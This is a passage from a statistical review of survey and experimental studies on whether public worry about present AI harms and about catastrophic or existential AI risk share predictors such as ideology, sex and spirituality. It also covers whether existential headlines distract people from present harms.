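# Whether concern about present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk share the same predictors

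## What it means for two worries about AI to share the same predictors

Public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two broad kinds. One is about present harms, which AI already causes or is close to causing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation, scams and privacy violations. The other is about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of civilisation, including permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

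Someone who fears that a bank's lending software will reject applicants because of their race is worried about a present harm. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, expressed the catastrophic kind of worry in a May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a survey in 2024.

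The two worries differ more in the scale of the harm than in its subject. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. False information seems like a present harm, but the experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, which is still far short of extinction. A survey question about misinformation can therefore measure either worry, depending on what the respondent has in mind.

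A predictor of a worry is a trait or value, such as sex, age or ideology, that is statistically associated with it, whether or not it causes the worry. Ideology here means a person's left-right or liberal-conservative position, not party membership. Whether the two kinds of worry share predictors is easy to confuse with other questions, including whether attention to one comes at the expense of the other, which is the central dispute between AI ethics and AI safety specialists.

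### Four separate questions

1. Which worry is stronger on average?
2. Do the worries correlate, so that a person who worries more than most about bias also tends to worry more than most about extinction?
3. Do the same traits predict both?
4. Does raising one worry lower the other?

The average strength of each worry is the easiest to measure and the least informative about the rest. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 and asked how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements about AI. Americans averaged 5.23 on the statement that AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment and 5.59 on the statement that unchecked AI could pose existential threats. Italians averaged 5.10 on unemployment and 4.85 on existential threats. Wording may explain some of the American gap, since "could"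 is easier to agree with than "is likely to". It probably does not explain all of it, because the German questionnaire has "will" in both statements and respondents still agreed more with the existential one, by 5.03 to 4.49.

These averages don't show whether the same people hold both worries. If everyone's answer about extinction rose by one point, the average would rise by one point, but the correlation between worry about extinction and worry about jobs would not change.

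Finding out whether one worry lowers the other takes an experiment. Researchers could give a random half of their respondents an article about extinction, then compare the two halves' concern about bias. Even if people who worry more about one problem also tend to worry more about the other, raising one worry could lower the other. Households with more money spend more on both food and travel, so the two kinds of spending correlate across households, but each pound a household spends on travel is a pound it can't spend on food. Worry could work the same way, but a single survey can't show whether it does.

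### Correlation, regression and factors

A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two things rise and fall together across people. At +1, you can predict exactly where someone is on one from how far they are above or below average on the other. At −1, the prediction is just as exact, but people above average on one are below average on the other. At 0, the two have no straight-line relationship.

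Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained. Variance measures how much people differ from one another, as the average squared distance from the mean. A trait that correlates at 0.21 with a worry accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in that worry. That share is small but common in opinion research. For comparison, country of residence accounted for about 5% of the variance in support for military AI among Jungherr and colleagues' respondents.

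A regression coefficient is how many points higher or lower an answer tends to be when a predictor is one unit higher, among people who are alike on everything else in the model. In the nine-country survey, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support for military AI, among respondents with the same age, gender, education, attitude to military force and other traits in the model. The coefficient can change if the model includes different traits. For example, if women worry more about AI and are also more liberal, ideology will look like a stronger predictor in a model that leaves out sex.

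Any comparison between two worries should therefore use models with the same list of traits. It should also test the difference between the coefficients. Suppose ideology has a coefficient of −0.12 for concern about bias, which is statistically significant, and one of −0.08 for concern about extinction, which is not. This doesn't show that ideology predicts only concern about bias, because the two coefficients may be well within each other's margin of error.

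Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations between all pairs of answers. If people who worry about scams also tend to worry about jobs, privacy and extinction, a single factor may account for most of the correlations. A factor that all worries about AI share can be called general concern. The part of a worry that general concern doesn't explain is specific to that worry.

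Surveys find that people who worry more about one AI risk tend to worry more about others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises with both the correlation between answers and the number of questions. Jungherr and colleagues combined four worries (unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threat) into one index with an alpha of 0.78. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, did the same with eight concerns and got 0.87. Both figures imply an average correlation between any two worries of roughly 0.46 or 0.47, and the second alpha is higher because its index has more questions.

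An index that adds worry about jobs to worry about extinction is a reasonable summary of how worried people are, but it can't show whether the two worries have different predictors.

### One shared factor, different predictors

Suppose two worries each have a variance of 1, with 0.49 coming from general concern and 0.51 from a part specific to that worry. If the specific parts are unrelated to general concern and to each other, the worries share only general concern and correlate at 0.49, close to what the surveys suggest.

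If conservatism correlates at −0.30 with the specific part of the worry about bias and with nothing else, its correlation with the whole worry is −0.30 × √0.51, or about −0.21, where 0.51 is the specific part's share of the variance. Its correlation with worry about extinction is 0. In this example, conservatives worry less than others about biased algorithms but just as much about extinction, even though the two worries share a strong factor.

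The same −0.21 for bias could come about in other ways:

| What conservatism correlates with | Worry about bias | Worry about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Specific part of bias (−0.30) | −0.21 | 0 |
| General concern (−0.30) | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Specific part of bias (−0.30) and of extinction (+0.30) | −0.21 | +0.21 |

The two worries correlate at 0.49 in every row, and only the column for extinction changes from row to row; the column for bias stays the same. So finding one dominant factor, as happened when 403 Americans rated sixteen worries about AI, doesn't show whether the worries share the same predictors.

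With two worries correlated at 0.49, a trait could in principle correlate at +0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. That is almost exactly the limit (0.505), and to reach it the trait would have to be practically identical to the gap between the worries, meaning how much more a person fears extinction than bias. Age or ideology is unlikely to come close to that, but there is still a lot of room for the predictors to differ. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the rule that two correlations determine the sign of the third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Here a trait would have to correlate with worry about bias at more than 0.87, in either direction, to determine even the sign of its correlation with worry about extinction.

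In real data too, a trait can predict one item in a nearly one-factor set without a detectable link to the total. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate people find six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units with no human involved. The factors for lethal and non-lethal uses correlate at 0.96, which makes them nearly one factor. The researchers also measured moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. Its standardised coefficient (a version that puts predictors on a common scale) was −0.02 for the six uses combined, too small to detect. It was 0.04 for the non-lethal uses and −0.17 for the fully autonomous lethal system. The researchers had not planned that last analysis in advance, so it deserves a little less weight.

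### How the format of a question distorts the answer

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Research on how it distorts agree-disagree questions was more than five decades old when Saris and Krosnick (2005) reviewed the problem in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*.

The habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content inflates correlations because the same people say yes to different questions. If this habit accounts for 20% of the variance in the answers to each of two questions, the answers will correlate at 0.20 even if the underlying opinions are unrelated. Factor analysis cannot separate this effect from a real common attitude when every statement is worded in the same direction. All four risk statements in the nine-country survey are worded that way,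 so some of what looks like general concern may be yes-saying.

The habit of agreeing with statements can also distort the correlation between a worry and its predictors. If agree-disagree statements measure the predictor trait too, yes-sayers score high on both the trait and the worry. If the habit again accounts for 20% of the variance, a true correlation of −0.10 between trait and worry appears as +0.12. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) ran 160 tests and found that the habit can severely distort relationships and even reverse their sign. The standard remedy is a balanced scale, in which half the statements express the opposite view, though the study's estimates varied with the choice of scale and statistical model.

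Ideology needs special care here, since some groups may say yes more than others. In surveys in the United States and China, Hill and Roberts reported in 2023 that acquiescence raised the apparent frequency of conspiracy beliefs and political misperceptions by up to 50%, and that the habit was more common among strongly ideological respondents. (They later corrected miscoded education values for 14 people.)

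Forced ranking has the opposite fault, since it removes general concern and leaves only the differences between specific worries. When a survey asks which of two risks worries people more, choosing one means not choosing the other, so the two answers correlate at −1 whatever people feel. Longer lists weaken this effect but don't remove it. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, describes two people who rank three occupations identically, although one would love all of them and the other dreads them all. Similarly, someone terrified by everything about AI and someone barely bothered by any of it can produce the same ranking.

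If the worked example used a forced choice, conservatism would correlate at about +0.21 with picking extinction over bias, measured as the gap between the two worries. The correlation arises because conservatives in the example worry less about bias, not because they worry more about extinction. A headline might still report that they worry more about extinction, because respondents could only show less worry about bias by picking extinction.

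The effect of question format varies in practice. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples that took personality tests in both formats, found meaningfully lower correlations between traits under forced choice, but the size of the drop varied widely. Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance on AI ranked 8th of 24 when AI experts picked their top three concerns and 20th when they rated severity. Something besides format could also explain that gap, because the experts rated severity only in their own fields but picked their top concerns from the whole list.

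### Constraint among elites and the public

The idea that ideology might divide officials and specialists over AI but not the public rests on an older argument in political science. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) defined constraint as how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. In his example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries.

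In his account, logic does little to tie these beliefs together. A few people assemble beliefs into packages, and others learn from them which beliefs go together. Learning this takes information and attention, and elites (politicians, officials, researchers, advocates) have far more of both than most voters. Someone who votes for a candidate because of promised tax cuts may never learn that supporters of tax cuts are also expected to oppose welfare.

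Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample. On a coefficient similar to a correlation, the average association between positions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The average association between issue positions and party preference was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public.

For AI, this predicts that ideology will be more closely linked to each worry among elites than among the general public. It does not predict the direction of the link, which depends on who combines the positions into an ideology. For example, the American temperance movement seemed to belong naturally to the small-town right when Converse wrote, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

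The gap between elites and the public has persisted since, though it may have narrowed. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, review evidence that constraint in the American public has grown and that simple correlations understate it, but they also cite an estimate that only about 20–40% of the public holds constrained opinions. Their own experiments tested what Converse called dynamic constraint, which is whether changing one attitude changes a related one. Mostly it did not, even among elites whose opinions correlated well. They used convenience samples, so the result may not generalise. If it does, politicians' worries about AI bias and extinction could both correlate strongly with ideology, and changing one worry could still leave the other unchanged.

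Converse allowed for one exception, though he had only fragmentary evidence for it. When every question is plainly about helping or hurting the same visible social group, the public's answers may show more constraint than those of elites, because people can rely on their feelings about the group. Worry about biased algorithms often involves such groups, but worry about human extinction does not. His reasoning suggests that if ideology divides ordinary people over AI, it is most likely to do so over bias.

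## Sixteen worries rated by 403 Americans

One American survey allows a rough test of Converse's reasoning as applied to bias and extinction. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and free tools on reasoning, recruited 403 people in the United States through its online platform, Positly, and asked them to rate sixteen worries about AI. Travis M. describes the method and results in *Study Report*.

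The researchers built the list from concerns about AI that they found on the internet or had heard themselves. Participants saw the worries one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They could rate all sixteen high or all sixteen low.

The table lists the worries from highest to lowest average rating, with the personal traits that correlate with each. Travis M. reports a correlation only if it is statistically significant and larger than 0.15 in either direction, so a dash doesn't mean the correlation is zero.

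| Rank | Worry | Reported correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | – |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | – |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | – |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | – |
| 5 | Concentration of power | – |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Spirituality 0.25, being a woman 0.17 |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | – |
| 8 | Ideological bias in AI | – |
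| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | – |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Conservatism −0.16 |
| 11 | Inequality | Conservatism −0.22, being a woman 0.17 |
| 12 | People secretly using AI | – |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Spirituality 0.20 |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | – |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Spirituality 0.21, religiosity 0.19 |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems themselves | Spirituality 0.16, religiosity 0.16 |

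Most of the averages are close together. *What concerns people about AI?* is a shortened version of the report, posted on the forum LessWrong. A reader's comment under it gives averages of 3.2 for misinformation, 2.8 for jobs and 2.24 for low-quality content. The average for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every domain, is between those for jobs and low-quality content. Only the suffering of AI systems averaged below 2, the score for "somewhat concerned".

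A random 200 participants read only a one-sentence definition of each worry, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The short definition of superintelligence describes an AI shaping civilisation "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", and only the longer description mentions "the end of all life on earth". About half the sample therefore rated superintelligence without reading about extinction, and some of them may have had something much milder in mind.

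The longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Travis M. concludes that extra detail does not meaningfully increase concern, but the study was too small to establish that. Judging from its comparison of women and men, the standard error for a difference between two halves of the sample is about 0.09, so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3 points. The experiment also lengthened all sixteen descriptions at once, so it can't show whether raising one worry lowers another.

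### One dominant factor

All the correlations between pairs of worries were positive, and they averaged 0.48. A factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 50% of the variance in the answers. The second figure follows almost entirely from the first, so the two results are closer to one test of whether people have an overall level of concern about AI, although Travis M. treats them as two tests that both support the idea.

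To see why, rescale the ratings so that each of the sixteen has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 16. Then add up each person's ratings. The variance of that sum is 16, for the ratings themselves, plus 240 × 0.48, because there are 120 pairs of worries and each pair counts twice. Dividing by 16 to allow for the number of ratings in the sum gives:

(16 + 240 × 0.48) / 16 = 1 + 15 × 0.48 = 8.2

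The first eigenvalue is about 8.2 if every pair of worries correlates at 0.48, and a little higher if the correlations vary around that average. It is the amount of variance captured by the best single summary of the ratings, where each rating has a variance of 1. That is 51% of the total variance of 16. If the worries were unrelated, the first eigenvalue would be 1, or about 6% of the total.

A first factor that explains "about 50%" of the variance is consistent with either a single attitude or two that overlap a lot. Suppose the worries fell into two groups of eight, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.375 between the groups. The average correlation would still be 0.48 and the first eigenvalue would still be 8.2, but the second eigenvalue would be 1 + 7 × 0.60 − 8 × 0.375 = 2.2, or 14% of the variance. If every pair correlated at 0.48, the second eigenvalue would be only 0.52,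 or 3%.

The choice of worries also makes it hard to find a separate factor for catastrophic risk. Superintelligence is the only item clearly about civilisation-scale harm, though ceding control to AI comes close and autonomous weapons might count. By a common rule of thumb, an analysis needs at least three items to identify a factor reliably. Experiments with news headlines, however, did find two factors, one for existential risks and one for immediate ones.

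### A check with four statements

A study on a different subject provides a check on the average correlation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom react to campaign chatbots. Before the experiment, they measured perceived AI risk with four statements about unemployment, loss of control over our lives, unintended escalation of military conflicts, and existential threats to humanity.

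Cronbach's alpha for the four was 0.82 in the United States. Solving the formula for alpha for the average correlation, with k as the number of statements, gives:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.82 / (4 − 3 × 0.82) = 0.53

The British alpha of 0.81 implies an average correlation of 0.52 between statements. The same two researchers gave a five-statement version of the scale to 1,850 people in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Its alpha was 0.83, which implies an average correlation of 0.49. Clearer Thinking's 0.48 is therefore unlikely to be due to its small sample.

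Answers to the four agree-disagree statements may correlate partly because some people tend to agree with any statement (acquiescence). Clearer Thinking instead asked people how concerned they were, which leaves less room for this tendency, and found nearly the same average correlation. Acquiescence is therefore probably not the main reason the worries correlate. Some people may still favour the high or low end of any scale, and neither survey can rule that out.

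The existential threat statement could correlate less strongly with the other three statements than the average of 0.53. It appears in three of the six pairs. If those pairs averaged 0.36 and the other three averaged 0.70, the overall average would still be 0.53.

The two surveys differ on which worry is stronger. In both of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's samples, existential threat had the highest average of the four statements. Americans gave it 5.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.10 for unemployment. In Clearer Thinking's survey, superintelligence came nine places below jobs. The word "could" in the existential statement may explain some of the difference, as it may in the nine-country survey.

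### Who worries more

Travis M. averaged each person's sixteen ratings and tested whether twelve traits predicted the average: age, gender, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, class, income, how urban the person's area is, religiosity, spirituality, and general, fiscal and social conservatism.

Only two of the twelve traits had effects that were both statistically significant and more than negligible. Women's average was 0.25 higher, apparently in points on the 0 to 4 scale, and people who called themselves more spiritual also worried more. Together, the twelve traits accounted for 8% of the variance. That figure is slightly too high, because twelve traits unrelated to worry about AI would account for about 3% by chance in a sample of this size.

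Self-rated knowledge of AI made no difference either, including in a test for a curved relationship. But only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to show how specialists differ from everyone else.

If Clearer Thinking checked all twelve traits against all sixteen worries, it made 192 comparisons, and about ten would be significant at the usual 5% level even if nothing were related. The 0.15 cutoff is much stricter. Fewer than one of the 192 should pass it by chance, but twelve did, counting fiscal and social conservatism separately, so most of those twelve correlations are probably real.

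Not all of these links would survive a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons and here would require a p-value below about 0.00026. The link between conservatism and worry about inequality easily meets that standard, as does the link between spirituality and worry about superintelligence. The link between conservatism and worry about bias has a p-value of 0.002, which is too high.

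The cutoff for reporting correlations may exaggerate how closely spirituality is tied to the stranger worries in particular. Spirituality correlates with worry about superintelligence, autonomous weapons, relationships with AI and the suffering of AI systems, and has no reported correlation with worry about jobs, scams or misinformation. But a correlation of 0.13 with worry about jobs would be statistically significant and still go unreported, and the gap of 0.07 between it and the correlation for superintelligence could easily be due to chance. Spirituality also predicts the average of all sixteen ratings, so some of its unreported correlations are probably positive.

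The five highest-rated worries have no reported predictor. Perhaps everyone shares them, or perhaps so many people rated them 3 or 4 that little variation was left to predict.

### Does ideology separate the worries?

More conservative participants worried less about inequality (correlation −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). The correlation with worry about inequality was almost the same for fiscal conservatism (−0.22) and social conservatism (−0.21). Travis M. suggests that conservatives carry their general attitudes toward inequality and discrimination over to AI.

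The rest of the list fits that explanation. Worry about job losses has no reported link to conservatism, even though the long description of inequality begins with people losing their jobs to AI. Worry about ideological bias in AI, which covers both progressive and conservative slants, has no reported link either. Conservatism seems to matter when the worry is about unequal outcomes or unfair treatment of groups.

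These results show that ideology predicts worry about two present harms. To show that it separates them from catastrophic risk, its correlation with worry about superintelligence would have to be different, and that correlation was not reported. Travis M. writes that conservatism was "not associated with any of the other 14" worries. With 403 people, however, any correlation stronger than about 0.10 is statistically significant, so a correlation of −0.12 would be significant but still fall below the reporting cutoff of 0.15. The correlation with worry about superintelligence could therefore be anywhere between −0.15 and +0.15.

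How much would it matter? When the same people answer both questions and a trait's correlations with the two worries are small, the standard error of the difference between those correlations is roughly:

√(2 × (1 − r) / n) = √(2 × 0.52 / 403) ≈ 0.05

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between the two worries, for which the average of 0.48 is a reasonable guess. A difference of about two standard errors, or 0.10, would be statistically significant.

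| If conservatism's correlation with worry about superintelligence is | Difference from inequality | Difference from bias |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.07 (1.4 standard errors) | 0.01 (0.2) |
| −0.10 | 0.12 (2.4) | 0.06 (1.2) |
| 0 | 0.22 (4.4) | 0.16 (3.2) |
| +0.15 | 0.37 (7.4) | 0.31 (6.2) |

If the missing correlation is below about −0.06, the study gives no good evidence that ideology predicts worry about superintelligence differently from worry about bias. If it is below about −0.12, the same is true even for worry about inequality.

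The result for overall concern gives a hint about conservatism's correlation with worry about superintelligence. If conservatism has no correlation with the average of all sixteen ratings, its correlations with the individual ratings must roughly cancel out. The correlations for inequality and bias add up to −0.38, so the other fourteen must add up to about +0.38, or +0.03 each. If superintelligence is typical of the fourteen, its correlation differs from the one for inequality by 0.25, or five standard errors. Even if conservatism correlated at −0.10 with overall concern, the fourteen would average about −0.05, and the difference would still be more than three standard errors.

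In this sample, ideology is probably more strongly related to worry about inequality than to worry about superintelligence. The evidence for a similar difference between bias and superintelligence is weaker. Superintelligence may not be typical of catastrophic risks, and inequality had the strongest of the sixteen correlations with conservatism, so chance probably inflated it somewhat. The difference is also modest, since conservatism accounts for about 5% of the variance in worry about inequality and under 3% for bias. Nothing in the results suggests that conservatives worry more than others about superintelligence. Later studies with other measures add to the evidence on conservatism.

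### Whether concern is "politicized"

Travis M. concludes more broadly that "Concern about AI has not been politicized. Yet." *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s shorter version of the report, limits this conclusion to October 2025, when Clearer Thinking collected the data.

The regression behind that conclusion is a weak test because it included all three measures of conservatism at once. Each coefficient is therefore based only on differences among people who score the same on the other two measures, and such people don't differ much on the third. If two of the measures explained 80% of the variance in the third, the standard error for the third would be √(1 / (1 − 0.80)) ≈ 2.2 times as large as if the measures were unrelated. The regression could easily miss a real link between ideology and overall concern. Averaging sixteen worries also dilutes any link that exists for only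 two of them.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Clearer Thinking reports no quotas for age, sex or party, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch used all three. About 74% of Clearer Thinking's participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, which suggests they were more interested in the subject than the general public. If the sample had few strong conservatives, its correlations with conservatism would be weaker than the national ones. For example, if ideology varied 20% less in the sample than in the country, a correlation of −0.22 would correspond to about −0.27 nationally.

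Larger surveys from around the same time found little division by party. The AI company Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the top fear in both parties, shared by 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. People disagreed mostly over how strongly they felt.

But the agreement may have been temporary. Pew Research Center surveys in 2021 and 2023 found Republicans about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but that gap had closed by 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). The word "yet" is therefore a little misleading, because overall concern had already differed by party.

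Polls from 2026 are harder to reconcile. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the questions also differ. The Wisconsin figures count anyone who sees at least some risk, while YouGov's count only those who see very serious risks. Democrats and Republicans could therefore agree that AI is risky but disagree about how much.

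In a poll released in October, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reports the poll, describes worries about AI as crossing party lines. That is some evidence that party doesn't separate worry about jobs from worry about losing control, although people can want the government to guard against something without being very worried about it. Neither item covers bias or inequality, the only topics where Clearer Thinking found links to conservatism.

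## Headline experiments that separated existential from immediate risks

Many critics of existential warnings think that alarm about human extinction makes people care less about biased software or lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs their argument that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment and gives technology executives a bigger voice, which distracts from the harms AI causes today. Most of this argument is about companies and governments, but an experiment can test whether it holds for individuals. If existential warnings distract people, someone who has just read about AI destroying humanity should rate present harms as less serious than someone who hasn't.

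Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks from AI, a second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that tone and political slant would not differ between groups.

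Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

The studies used three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem.
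- **Likelihood:** how likely an outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant an outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the capability question might mix up likelihood and impact, so Study 2 measured those two separately. Study 3 measured all three. Participants rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome in the first two studies, and all the statements in Study 3.

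None of the three questions asks how worried people are. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still lose sleep over it.

### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings. Adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses tested, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
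|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
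| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on perceived immediate risks were also positive, but only the one from Study 1 was significant after adjustment.

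The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold, and Study 3 found a small rise instead. Still, the drop may not be a fluke. Judging from the published p-values, the two estimates differ by about 2.5 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one immediate risk, so the studies may have measured slightly different things. People who have just read about extinction may also see unemployment as less "significant", even if they worry about it as much as before.

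The unweighted average of the two estimates is about −0.15 points on the ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small drop in perceived impact is still possible.

Study 3 best shows how much distraction the experiments rule out. Participants rated immediate risks on ten-point scales, and the range of plausible effects implied by each rating's p-value goes no lower than a fall of about 0.2 points. If five headlines about extinction distract Americans from present harms, they probably lower these ratings by no more than that.

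### How far the results refute distraction

The results are strong evidence that brief exposure to headlines about existential risk does not cause a large loss of concern about immediate risks. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, welcomed the article and said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post that quotes him, goes further, claiming the results show that existential headlines "clearly increase" concern about immediate risks. That claim is too strong, because the evidence for an increase comes mainly from Study 1, and Study 3 found only small rises that, after adjustment, could be due to chance.

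Any rise might also reflect a belief that AI is powerful rather than greater worry. People who read that AI could end civilisation may conclude that it can do more of everything, including taking jobs. One test would be to check whether existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to bring benefits. Some of the effect could also come from reading anything about AI, because the control group read no headlines.

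In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. In Study 3, they rated existential risks lower than immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The LessWrong post is right that this shows people consider existential harm less likely, which isn't the same as worrying about it less. Many people worry more about a house fire than a burst pipe, even though they think the fire is less likely.

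Distraction can also mean that present harms lose some of their lead over existential risks, even if people remain just as concerned about them. On the five-point capability scale, existential headlines raised ratings of existential risks by 0.10 points more than ratings of immediate risks in Study 1, and by 0.13 points more in Study 3. The lead of immediate risks therefore shrank slightly. This could matter when someone has only one donation to make or one letter to write, although survey participants can rate every risk as highly as they like. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and gave them a petition for responsible AI development to sign. Those results would test this version of the hypothesis more directly, but the article focuses on the three ratings.

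A commenter under the LessWrong post points out that news about present harms could still affect existential worry, even though existential warnings don't reduce concern about present harms. People who read about biased hiring software might come to see AI as a mundane technology with ordinary faults, which would make extinction sound far-fetched. Or they might trust AI companies less and worry more about everything. The experiments included a group that read only about immediate risks, so researchers can estimate this effect from the data, which Hoes and Gilardi have made public. The article's text doesn't report an estimate. It also doesn't break the results down by ideology, although the balanced samples would suit that analysis well.

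Five headlines are also a weak treatment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI existential risk. Attendees' median probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, though people who already knew the subject well moved less. The audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, so the general public might react differently. Still, if distraction appears only when people's beliefs change a lot, an event like this is a stronger test than a page of headlines. The philosophical analysis of the distraction argument also suggests that distraction is more plausible when a warning is very abstract and explicitly plays down current harms. An essay arguing that bias is trivial next to extinction might have effects that a headline about extinction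 doesn't.

The experiments also did not test for distraction among advocates and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects regulatory attention and funding.

### Two factors in one study, one in another

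Hoes and Gilardi mention a factor analysis in which existential and immediate risks "load onto different factors", and conclude that the two are distinct constructs. An answer loads onto a factor when it rises and falls with it. This result can be consistent with Clearer Thinking's one dominant factor, because two separate factors can still be strongly correlated. General concern would then be what the two factors share.

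Finding two factors is by itself weak evidence of how distinct they are, especially in a large sample. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, two factors fitted 7,903 people's answers about military AI significantly better than one (p < 0.001), even though the two correlated at 0.96. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't give the correlation between their factors, which could be low enough (say, 0.3) that people hold two largely separate opinions, or high enough (say, 0.9) that it would hardly matter which of the two a survey measured.

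The number of questions about each kind of risk also affects the result. In the earlier example, sixteen worries fell into two groups, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.375 between them. If one group is about present harms and the other about catastrophe, the factors behind them correlate at 0.375 / 0.60, or about 0.63. The table keeps those correlations and changes only how many of the sixteen worries are in each group.

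| Present-harm worries | Catastrophic worries | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 2 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 3 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.2 | 2.2 |

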